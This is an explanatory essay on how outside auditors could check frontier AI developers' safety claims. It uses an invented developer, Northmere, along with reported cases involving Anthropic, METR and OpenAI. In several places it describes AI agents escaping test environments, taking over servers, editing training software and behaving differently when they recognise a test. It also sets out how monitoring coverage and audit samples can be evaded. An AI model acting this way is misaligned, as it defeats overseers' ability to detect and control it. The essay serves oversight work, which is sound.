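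Anthropic could have avoided much of this by defining its threshold more precisely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the August report's threshold definitions were already more detailed than the earlier ones. A version that an auditor could test would also fix the baseline period and the index, include every internal model within two weeks of the end of its training, and treat the threshold as crossed once the central estimate reached 1.8. It would name the person who must make the determination each month. The figure of 1.8 is arbitrary, but a warning threshold should go off slightly early so that the company has time to put its safeguards in place.

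### The AI Assurance Levels

METR's confidence in its conclusion depends on how much it saw and how much it had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this basis with their AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Could the company deceive the auditor? | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, mainly about particular systems | Heavy | Yes | The best existing practice; the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
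| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a view of risks across the company | Less | Yes, with more effort | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wide range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Little | With difficulty | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's account without trusting it | None on anything important | Not in any way that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

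Northmere, for example, claims that an engineer reads the monitoring log every day. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the written procedure and question the manager responsible. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview the engineer and choose which days' entries to inspect. At AAL-3, the auditor might take the entries directly from Northmere's systems and compare them with records of when the engineer was logged in. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the log is complete and that Northmere isn't running other copies of its AI elsewhere, perhaps by accounting for what every chip was doing.

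A larger sample makes an auditor less likely to miss problems by chance, but detecting deception requires this kind of access. Suppose Northmere mishandled 5% of its incidents and an auditor examines 60 at random. The chance that none of the 60 was mishandled is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. But this assumes that Northmere supplied a full list. If somebody removed the mishandled incidents first, the auditor could examine 600 and find nothing wrong.

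METR's reviews of Anthropic differ considerably from one another. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. The review meets AAL-1 at most, and arguably falls below it.

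The assessment of the research speed-up went much further, using internal data and staff interviews, and approaches AAL-2 on the one question it covered. It still depended on Anthropic's word in important ways. Anthropic supplied the data, kept the most sensitive subjects out of the interviews, and withheld a few relevant items. Two of its researchers collected much of the data and helped analyse it. METR could notice an inconsistency between the benchmark scores and the interviews, but could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it. There is no sign of such an attempt, and Anthropic had little reason to overstate the speed-up, because its own policy attached new duties to faster research.

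A high assurance level also does not mean that the company is safe. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Northmere is dangerous. The numbering may confuse people, since "level one" often means the best in everyday rankings.

### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions fails. Auditors would periodically re-examine things that change slowly, such as governance, do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

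An auditor at Northmere could write: "Staff reviewed every serious alert between January and March. This finding holds until 30 September, provided that Northmere runs no more than 600 internal copies, keeps at least four reviewers, and doesn't give the copies access to new systems." Without the conditions, Northmere could dismiss the reviewers in April and still cite the finding throughout the summer. Someone also has to notice when a condition fails, and that shouldn't be left to Northmere alone, so the auditor needs either a direct feed of these numbers or a duty on Northmere to report any change within days.

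Improvements also make findings out of date. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters. An October audit of its security would probably now be too harsh.

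When research speeds up, findings about models go out of date sooner. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and Anthropic has since trained several stronger ones. If its models now improve about twice as fast as before, they change about as much between yearly audits as they used to change in two years.

### What auditors promise and what the public hears

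Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what an audit establishes and what people think it establishes. Many investors take a clean audit to mean that the business is sound and that nobody has committed fraud. The auditor has given only reasonable, not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt soon afterwards.

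The same gap appeared within a day of METR's report. METR gave a highly uncertain estimate for well-specified tasks. KSL opens its story by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and gives METR's qualification only further down. Mother Jones quotes Cotra's view that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That is her own extrapolation, not METR's finding, though METR did warn of a significant risk that progress could accelerate further.

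Reassuring findings are just as easy to overstate. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from one set of Anthropic's models was low, and a salesperson could shorten this to "independently assessed as low risk". A customer would then think that METR had vouched for Anthropic's later models, its security and its management, although METR's conclusion covered none of these.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard audit reports that set out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. These would help people who read the reports, but most people will see only one sentence in a news story or an advertisement. The auditor should write that sentence and include the main limitation in it. For Northmere, it could read, "From January to March, Northmere's staff reviewed on time the serious alerts we sampled, but we did not examine whether its models are safe." Northmere's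 contract should forbid the company from quoting the first half alone.

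## What an auditor would examine, area by area

To support a conclusion about Northmere, the invented developer, an auditor has to test whether its controls exist and whether they work. Before its 2017 data breach, the American credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, and an auditor who read only the policies would have found little wrong. But Gomez and colleagues recount that attackers got in through known flaws that nobody had patched.

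Organisation charts and policies mainly record what a company intended, and written procedures describe how a control should run. An auditor can establish what people did from interviews, incident records, logs and test results, but companies are least willing to share this material.

| Area | Question | Documents | People | Finding that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to delay or stop work | Can someone stop a dangerous project, and do they when the rules require it? | Safety framework, release checklists, minutes, stop orders | Whoever can order a stop, release managers, staff who gave warnings | Northmere released a model while a blocking objection was open |
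| Risk assessments | Do the published results match the tests that staff ran? | Full test history, drafts of risk reports, records of model versions | Testers, authors, whoever approved the wording | Staff left out a bad result without a good reason |
| Internal deployment | Does the company know what its own AI agents are doing? | List of running agents, permissions, monitoring and computing records | Agents' owners, reviewers, infrastructure engineers | An agent can change important systems, and nobody monitors it or answers for it |
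| Incident handling | Do staff record every serious incident and escalate it in time? | Incident register and files, raw alerts, outside complaints | On-call staff, incident leads, chief safety officer | More late escalations than the limit set in advance, or a serious incident missing from the register |
| Information security | Who could steal or alter the models and records? | Access lists, penetration-test reports, repair records | Security engineers, system administrators | A serious known flaw stayed open past its deadline, or a former employee can still open the model weights |
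| Staffing, pay and safety culture | Can safety staff deliver bad news without suffering for it? | Workloads, bonus rules, promotion and exit records | Staff at every level, contractors, recent leavers | Safety managers earn bonuses for meeting release dates, or critics fare worse than comparable colleagues |

An audit this broad would take months. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a multi-month audit at their second assurance level would cost $1 million or more. Auditors would also need wide access, because evidence about one area often turns up in another. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote on X that auditors need an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", according to Boise State Public Radio.

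### Authority to delay or stop work

An auditor can test this authority by following one decision from the first warning to the outcome. The auditor should pick the warning from the raw alerts or engineers' reports because, if asked for an example, the company will offer one it handled well.

At Northmere, an engineer reports on 3 March that the internal copies can edit the software that trains the next model. On 5 March a colleague grades the problem as serious. Under Northmere's safety framework, that grade blocks any release until someone fixes the problem. The safety committee meets on 9 March, and the minutes contain only the words "no open issues". Northmere releases the model on 10 March, and the engineers fix the problem on 24 March. This is a failure whatever the cause, but the auditor still needs to find out why it happened.

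The auditor therefore compares the minutes with the messages that staff sent that week. The messages may show that the committee's chair never received the report, in which case Northmere has to repair its escalation chain. Or they may show that a manager asked the engineer to raise it again after the launch, a problem that a new form wouldn't fix. Minutes often leave out such exchanges because the writer expects lawyers to read them. The search can be limited to a few people and a few days. OpenAI's embedded assessors couldn't do even this if, as one critic says, they have no access to the company's internal Slack.

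Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. A company with no such cases may have ignored its framework or may never have had a reason to stop, so the auditor also has to count the occasions when the rules required a stop. If the rules required six stops and Northmere made five, the auditor investigates the one it missed. If they required none in three years of rapid progress, the thresholds may be too high. The same count at OpenAI would show how often its leaders have overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

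An unannounced drill with a harmless run would show whether the person on duty is willing to order a shutdown, how long it takes, and whether every copy stops.

### The integrity of risk assessments

An auditor can check a risk assessment by repeating some of its tests. At their second assurance level, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rerun a sample of internal evaluations and confirm that staff conducted them as described. The auditor needs the same version of the model that staff tested, and can confirm the match with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between the version that passed the safety tests and the version in use.

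Results vary by chance, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference matters. Northmere might report that its model completed 12 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, while the auditor's rerun gives 19. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model and the test were identical. If the figures were 120 and 190 out of 1,000, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap.

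Repeating the published test doesn't reveal the runs that Northmere left out. If attacks on the model have a true success rate of 15% and staff run the 100-attack test five times, the lowest of the five results will average about 11%. Northmere could publish only that result, and the figure would be genuine. The auditor should ask for the history of every run, including abandoned ones, and check it against records of the company's computer activity.

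Repeating a weak test also produces the same reassuring result, so the auditor has to add tests of its own. Brundage and colleagues want these run where the company can't observe them, because otherwise it could prepare its models to pass. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found. An auditor can check for this by running the same task in a setting that resembles the model's everyday work.

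An auditor should examine the wording of a risk report as carefully as its numbers. If the published version is milder than the testers' draft, the auditor should find out who changed it and whether they had new evidence. When a company reports that it has fixed a problem found in testing, the auditor can check whether the fix addressed the underlying weakness or only the exact request that exposed it.

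Transluce's pilot at OpenAI covers part of this area. Transluce's staff will receive a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and can ask for more, though OpenAI decides whether to provide them. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Its unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

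A public list of refusals is valuable because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate reason. If Northmere won't hand over its test history, the auditor should count the refusal against it. Otherwise a company with something to hide would benefit from refusing.

### Oversight of internal deployment

An auditor can quantify a claim of constant oversight, such as the one the California Attorney General attributes to OpenAI, by measuring coverage, the share of running agents that the company monitors.

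Northmere believes it runs 400 copies of its model and monitors 310 of them, or 78%. The auditor lists everything running on the company's chips and finds 460 copies, so the true coverage is 310/460, or 67%. The auditor then checks what the 150 unmonitored copies can do. The gap is minor if a copy can only summarise documents, but serious if it can change the training software.

Brundage and colleagues call this record-keeping compute accounting. They note that gaps in it may mean that a company doesn't understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor. The work is technically difficult, so auditors working at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take many claims about computing on trust.

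Monitoring also takes people. If three reviewers each work seven hours a day and share 9,000 daily alerts, they have about eight seconds for each alert. An auditor can calculate this quickly and may learn more from it than from the monitoring policy.

To check who is responsible for the company's AI agents, the auditor could pick 40 at random and find the employee assigned to each. The auditor would then ask each employee privately what the agent is working on, what it can change and how to stop it. Some of the assigned employees may have left the company, or may not know that the agent is still running.

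To check records, the auditor can pick one change to an important system and trace it back. Northmere should be able to identify which agent made the change, what task it was doing, who gave it permission and who reviewed the result. If Northmere can't do this during normal operations, it will struggle to do it after an incident.

An outsider could also check a company's claims about its monitoring by comparing its list of monitored agents with an independent list of running agents. METR's Frontier Risk Report largely had to rely on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions at OpenAI, but only for selected models, so it can't calculate monitoring coverage across the company.

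### Sampling the incident files

Northmere's escalation rule requires staff to tell the chief safety officer about a serious event within four hours. Northmere's register lists 900 such events, too many to read closely, so the auditor uses a random-number generator to choose a sample, with no input from Northmere's staff. For each sampled event, the auditor compares the automatically recorded time of the first alert with the time the officer received the message.

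The size of the sample depends on how many breaches the auditor wants to rule out. If 5% of the files breach the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen files are all clean is about 0.95ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be below 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The auditor therefore needs 59 files, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485. If none of the 59 shows a breach, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the files breach the rule. More exactly, if 5% or more of the files did, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no breaches.

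| Breach rate to rule out | Files needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If one of 59 files shows a breach, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true breach rate is below about 8%. To rule out a rate of 5% while allowing for one breach, the auditor needs 93 files. The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of breaches allowed at the start, because someone who keeps adding files until the result looks acceptable will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

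An auditor can sample fewer files when the incident register is small. If Northmere had only 120 incidents, finding no breaches in 47 files would be enough to rule out a 5% breach rate. An auditor should read every file when there are only about 80, as with OpenAI's reported losses of control. California says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

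A low breach rate can also obscure the most serious incident. Even 1% of Northmere's 900 files is nine incidents, and one of those could be an agent taking over a server. It would be sensible to read every file in the highest severity category and sample only the rest.

### Incidents that nobody filed

The 59 clean files support a conclusion only about the register, because an incident that staff never filed can't appear in the sample.

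The auditor therefore also has to work from the raw records back to the register. At Northmere, the auditor draws 1,000 machine alerts at random. Two specialists, who don't know which alerts led to a file, decide which ones meet the definition of a serious event. They find 12 separate events, only four of which are in the register.

If a third of all serious events reach the register, its 900 entries imply about 2,700 events, so staff never filed about 1,800. Unless someone escalated those informally, Northmere breached its rule in about two-thirds of cases, even though all 59 sampled files were clean. The estimate depends on 12 events, so the true share in the register could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%, but even at 65%, about a third of serious events would be missing. The method probably overstates the share slightly, because an event that sets off many alerts is more likely both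 to appear in the sample and to have a file.

Alerts are only one kind of raw record. Staff who deal with a serious problem also page colleagues, reset passwords, rebuild servers and stop runs, and each of these actions should leave a trace. The auditor can choose 30 emergency password resets and ask what caused each one.

None of this finds events the company's systems never recorded, so the auditor also needs outside sources. AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. An auditor can collect incidents known to researchers, victims and other developers, and check when each entered the register. An entry dated the day after a researcher's email would suggest that the company's monitoring had missed the incident.

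An auditor can also apply the completeness test to what a company tells the public. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promises transparency "even when significance is uncertain". An auditor could list the incidents whose significance OpenAI's staff considered uncertain and count how many the company disclosed.

Routine deletion can erase the data that all of these tests depend on. In a sample audit report, Gomez and colleagues include a finding that a company had erased key data under its normal retention rules before an investigation. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. An auditor should ask the company to suspend deletion on the day the audit begins.

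### Information security

An auditor can learn a good deal about the security of model weights without opening them. Northmere should have a list of every person and program with access to the weights, and the auditor can compare it with the current staff list and with what each job requires. The auditor can then pick 25 people who have left since January and check when Northmere closed their accounts.

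To catch a failure like Equifax's, the auditor checks the repair date of every serious flaw found in the last penetration test and asks the testers to try exploiting it again. A company sometimes has a sound reason to leave a flaw open for a while, in which case the file should name the person who accepted the risk and give a date for the repair.

Companies often hire penetration testers separately from other examiners, but Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the testers' findings so that the audit leaves no gap between ordinary security and dangers specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. They report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen and think other thefts have probably not been made public. The auditor should therefore ask about past thefts as well as present defences.

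Auditors are a security risk, and Gomez and colleagues propose reducing it by dividing them into two groups. General auditors would read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would examine the most sensitive material in a clean room, an isolated environment from which they can't copy anything out. The company would log everything the specialists do there. Logging helps protect the company's secrets, but it also lets the company see what the specialists are looking at, which is a problem when they are following up a confidential tip.

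### Staffing, pay and safety culture

An auditor can use staffing figures to find pressure that nobody has put in writing. If Northmere had ten safety staff for four model releases last year and has eight for nine releases this year, each person's share of the work has nearly tripled. The auditor can then compare the depth of testing in the two years.

Pay rules are easy to check and important, because a safety manager who loses a bonus when a release is late has a personal reason to find the model acceptable. Promotions are harder to interpret. Suppose half of Northmere's engineers were promoted over two years, but only one of the six who had filed safety concerns was. If promotions were fair, one or none of the six would still be promoted about 11% of the time, so the auditor should look into the individual cases before alleging retaliation.

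Private interviews, with the protections for staff described earlier, help explain such figures. The auditor should ask about particular events, such as "When did someone last stop a run, and what happened to them afterwards?", because almost everyone agrees that safety is a priority when asked. If an executive describes the policy but three engineers independently name the same colleague and week, the auditor knows which records to request.

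An auditor would choose some interviewees at random from the staff list to get a picture of the whole company, which a list of pre-approved contacts can't provide. The auditor would use records of how decisions were made to find others who saw something important.

### What safety-culture surveys can measure

Safety culture means the shared habits and assumptions that affect how people treat risk, particularly when nobody is checking. The term spread through the nuclear industry after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and operators and regulators have since used surveys to measure safety culture.

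*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed survey answers from almost 2,900 people at 63 nuclear sites. The questions covered topics such as managers' commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training. Sites with better scores tended to perform better on safety measures from the same period, but the evidence about later performance was weaker. This makes surveys useful but doesn't prove that culture caused the difference, because staff at a plant that has just had a bad year may give worse answers.

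The expert review of Boeing that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes combined surveys with other evidence. The panel, which reported in February 2024, used seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also warned that Boeing could still use salary decisions and the order of furloughs to retaliate against employees who did certification work.

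A survey can therefore measure how much pressure people feel, whether they expect punishment for speaking up, and how far managers' views differ from those of their staff. It can also track these answers over time and identify teams whose answers are unusually bad. It can't measure how dangerous the company's models are, and confident employees may all have missed a hazard.

A staff survey can overstate how free people feel to raise concerns if those who are afraid don't answer it. Suppose Northmere surveys its 50 safety staff, 30 reply, and 27 of them say they feel free to raise concerns. The company could report this as 90%. If all 20 who didn't reply were afraid to answer, the true figure would be 27 out of 50, or 54%. The auditor should run the survey itself, withhold individual answers from the company, and report the response rate with every result.

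Frontier developers also have no past scores to compare themselves with. There are too few of them to repeat the nuclear study, so the most useful comparisons will be between teams and over time. Brundage and colleagues list a safety-culture assessment only at their third assurance level, which they considered not yet feasible. A simple confidential survey needs much less access than the rest of that level, so auditors could run one sooner.

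### Internal audit departments

An outside auditor who visits once a year will miss a great deal. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of roughly one major model release every 110 days, which means about three releases between annual visits. They argue that an internal audit department reporting to the board could supply evidence throughout the year, including through continuous auditing, in which software checks controls as they operate.

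At Northmere, one program could compare the list of running agents every night with the list of monitored ones. Another could pick five alerts a week for an internal auditor to trace back to the register. The outside auditor would then have a year of dated results, and could see that coverage fell to 40% in May even if it was back at 95% on the day of the visit. Internal auditors already work within the company's security controls and can check months later whether a promised repair is still in place.

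Periodic audit work would continue alongside the automated checks. Gomez and colleagues give an example of an annual plan with 100 days for auditing the company's tests of cyber capabilities and 80 for auditing its response to incidents. A rapid review after an unexpected event might take six to eight weeks. They favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when necessary, since few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Continuous auditing is the least mature of these methods, and someone also has to check the software it uses.

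Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance alone. An outside auditor can still use its work, but should be suspicious if:

- the chief executive, rather than the board, can hire, dismiss or set the pay of the chief auditor;
- internal auditors are reviewing controls that they recently helped to design;
- the annual plan covers expense claims and office security but never reaches the internal AI agents;
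- managers can edit reports before the board sees them;
- the department closes its findings when a manager promises a repair, without testing it.

The outside auditor can measure the internal audit department's reliability by repeating some of its work. If the auditor reran 25 of Northmere's internal checks and disagreed with eight, it would have to gather most of its evidence itself. It should also read the drafts of unfavourable reports and find out which planned audits the company cancelled, because even a department that does honest work may have been overruled on what to examine.

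### Complete records and excessive risk

A company can pass nearly all of these checks and still be dangerous. Suppose Northmere has repaired its register, and 14 serious warnings about its tests reach the chief safety officer during the year, each within four hours. The minutes match the messages. Each time, the company's leaders estimate a 2% chance that an agent will get out of its test environment, decide that a delay would cost too much, and let the test continue. They sign every decision and record their reasons.

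A compliance audit would find nothing wrong. But an auditor can also examine the 14 decisions together, which the leaders may never have done. If each test carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one escape was 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. The leaders accepted this risk over 14 decisions, even if they would have refused it in a single decision.

The auditor can then compare the estimates with what happened. If agents escaped in four of the 14 tests, the leaders' estimate was almost certainly too low, because a 2% risk would produce four or more escapes in only about one such year in 7,000. One mistaken estimate is forgivable, but it is much harder to excuse leaders who wrote "2%" again after the third escape.

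California makes a similar accusation about OpenAI's tests of increasingly powerful models, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI disputes the state's account. An auditor would want to see what risk OpenAI's leaders expected before each test and whether they changed their estimates after each failure.

Northmere's leaders might reply that the benefits of their research justify the risk, but the people who could be harmed had no part in the decision. An auditor can't settle whether the leaders are right from a sample of files, but it can ask outside experts to judge the same warnings without telling them what Northmere decided. If most of the experts would have stopped ten of the 14 tests, that is good evidence that the leaders accept more risk than other informed people would.

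The auditor should report both that Northmere followed its procedures and that its leaders repeatedly accepted risks they had reason to know were higher than they claimed. If the board approved all 14 decisions, a confidential report to the board probably won't change much. The report has to reach a regulator with the power to stop the tests.
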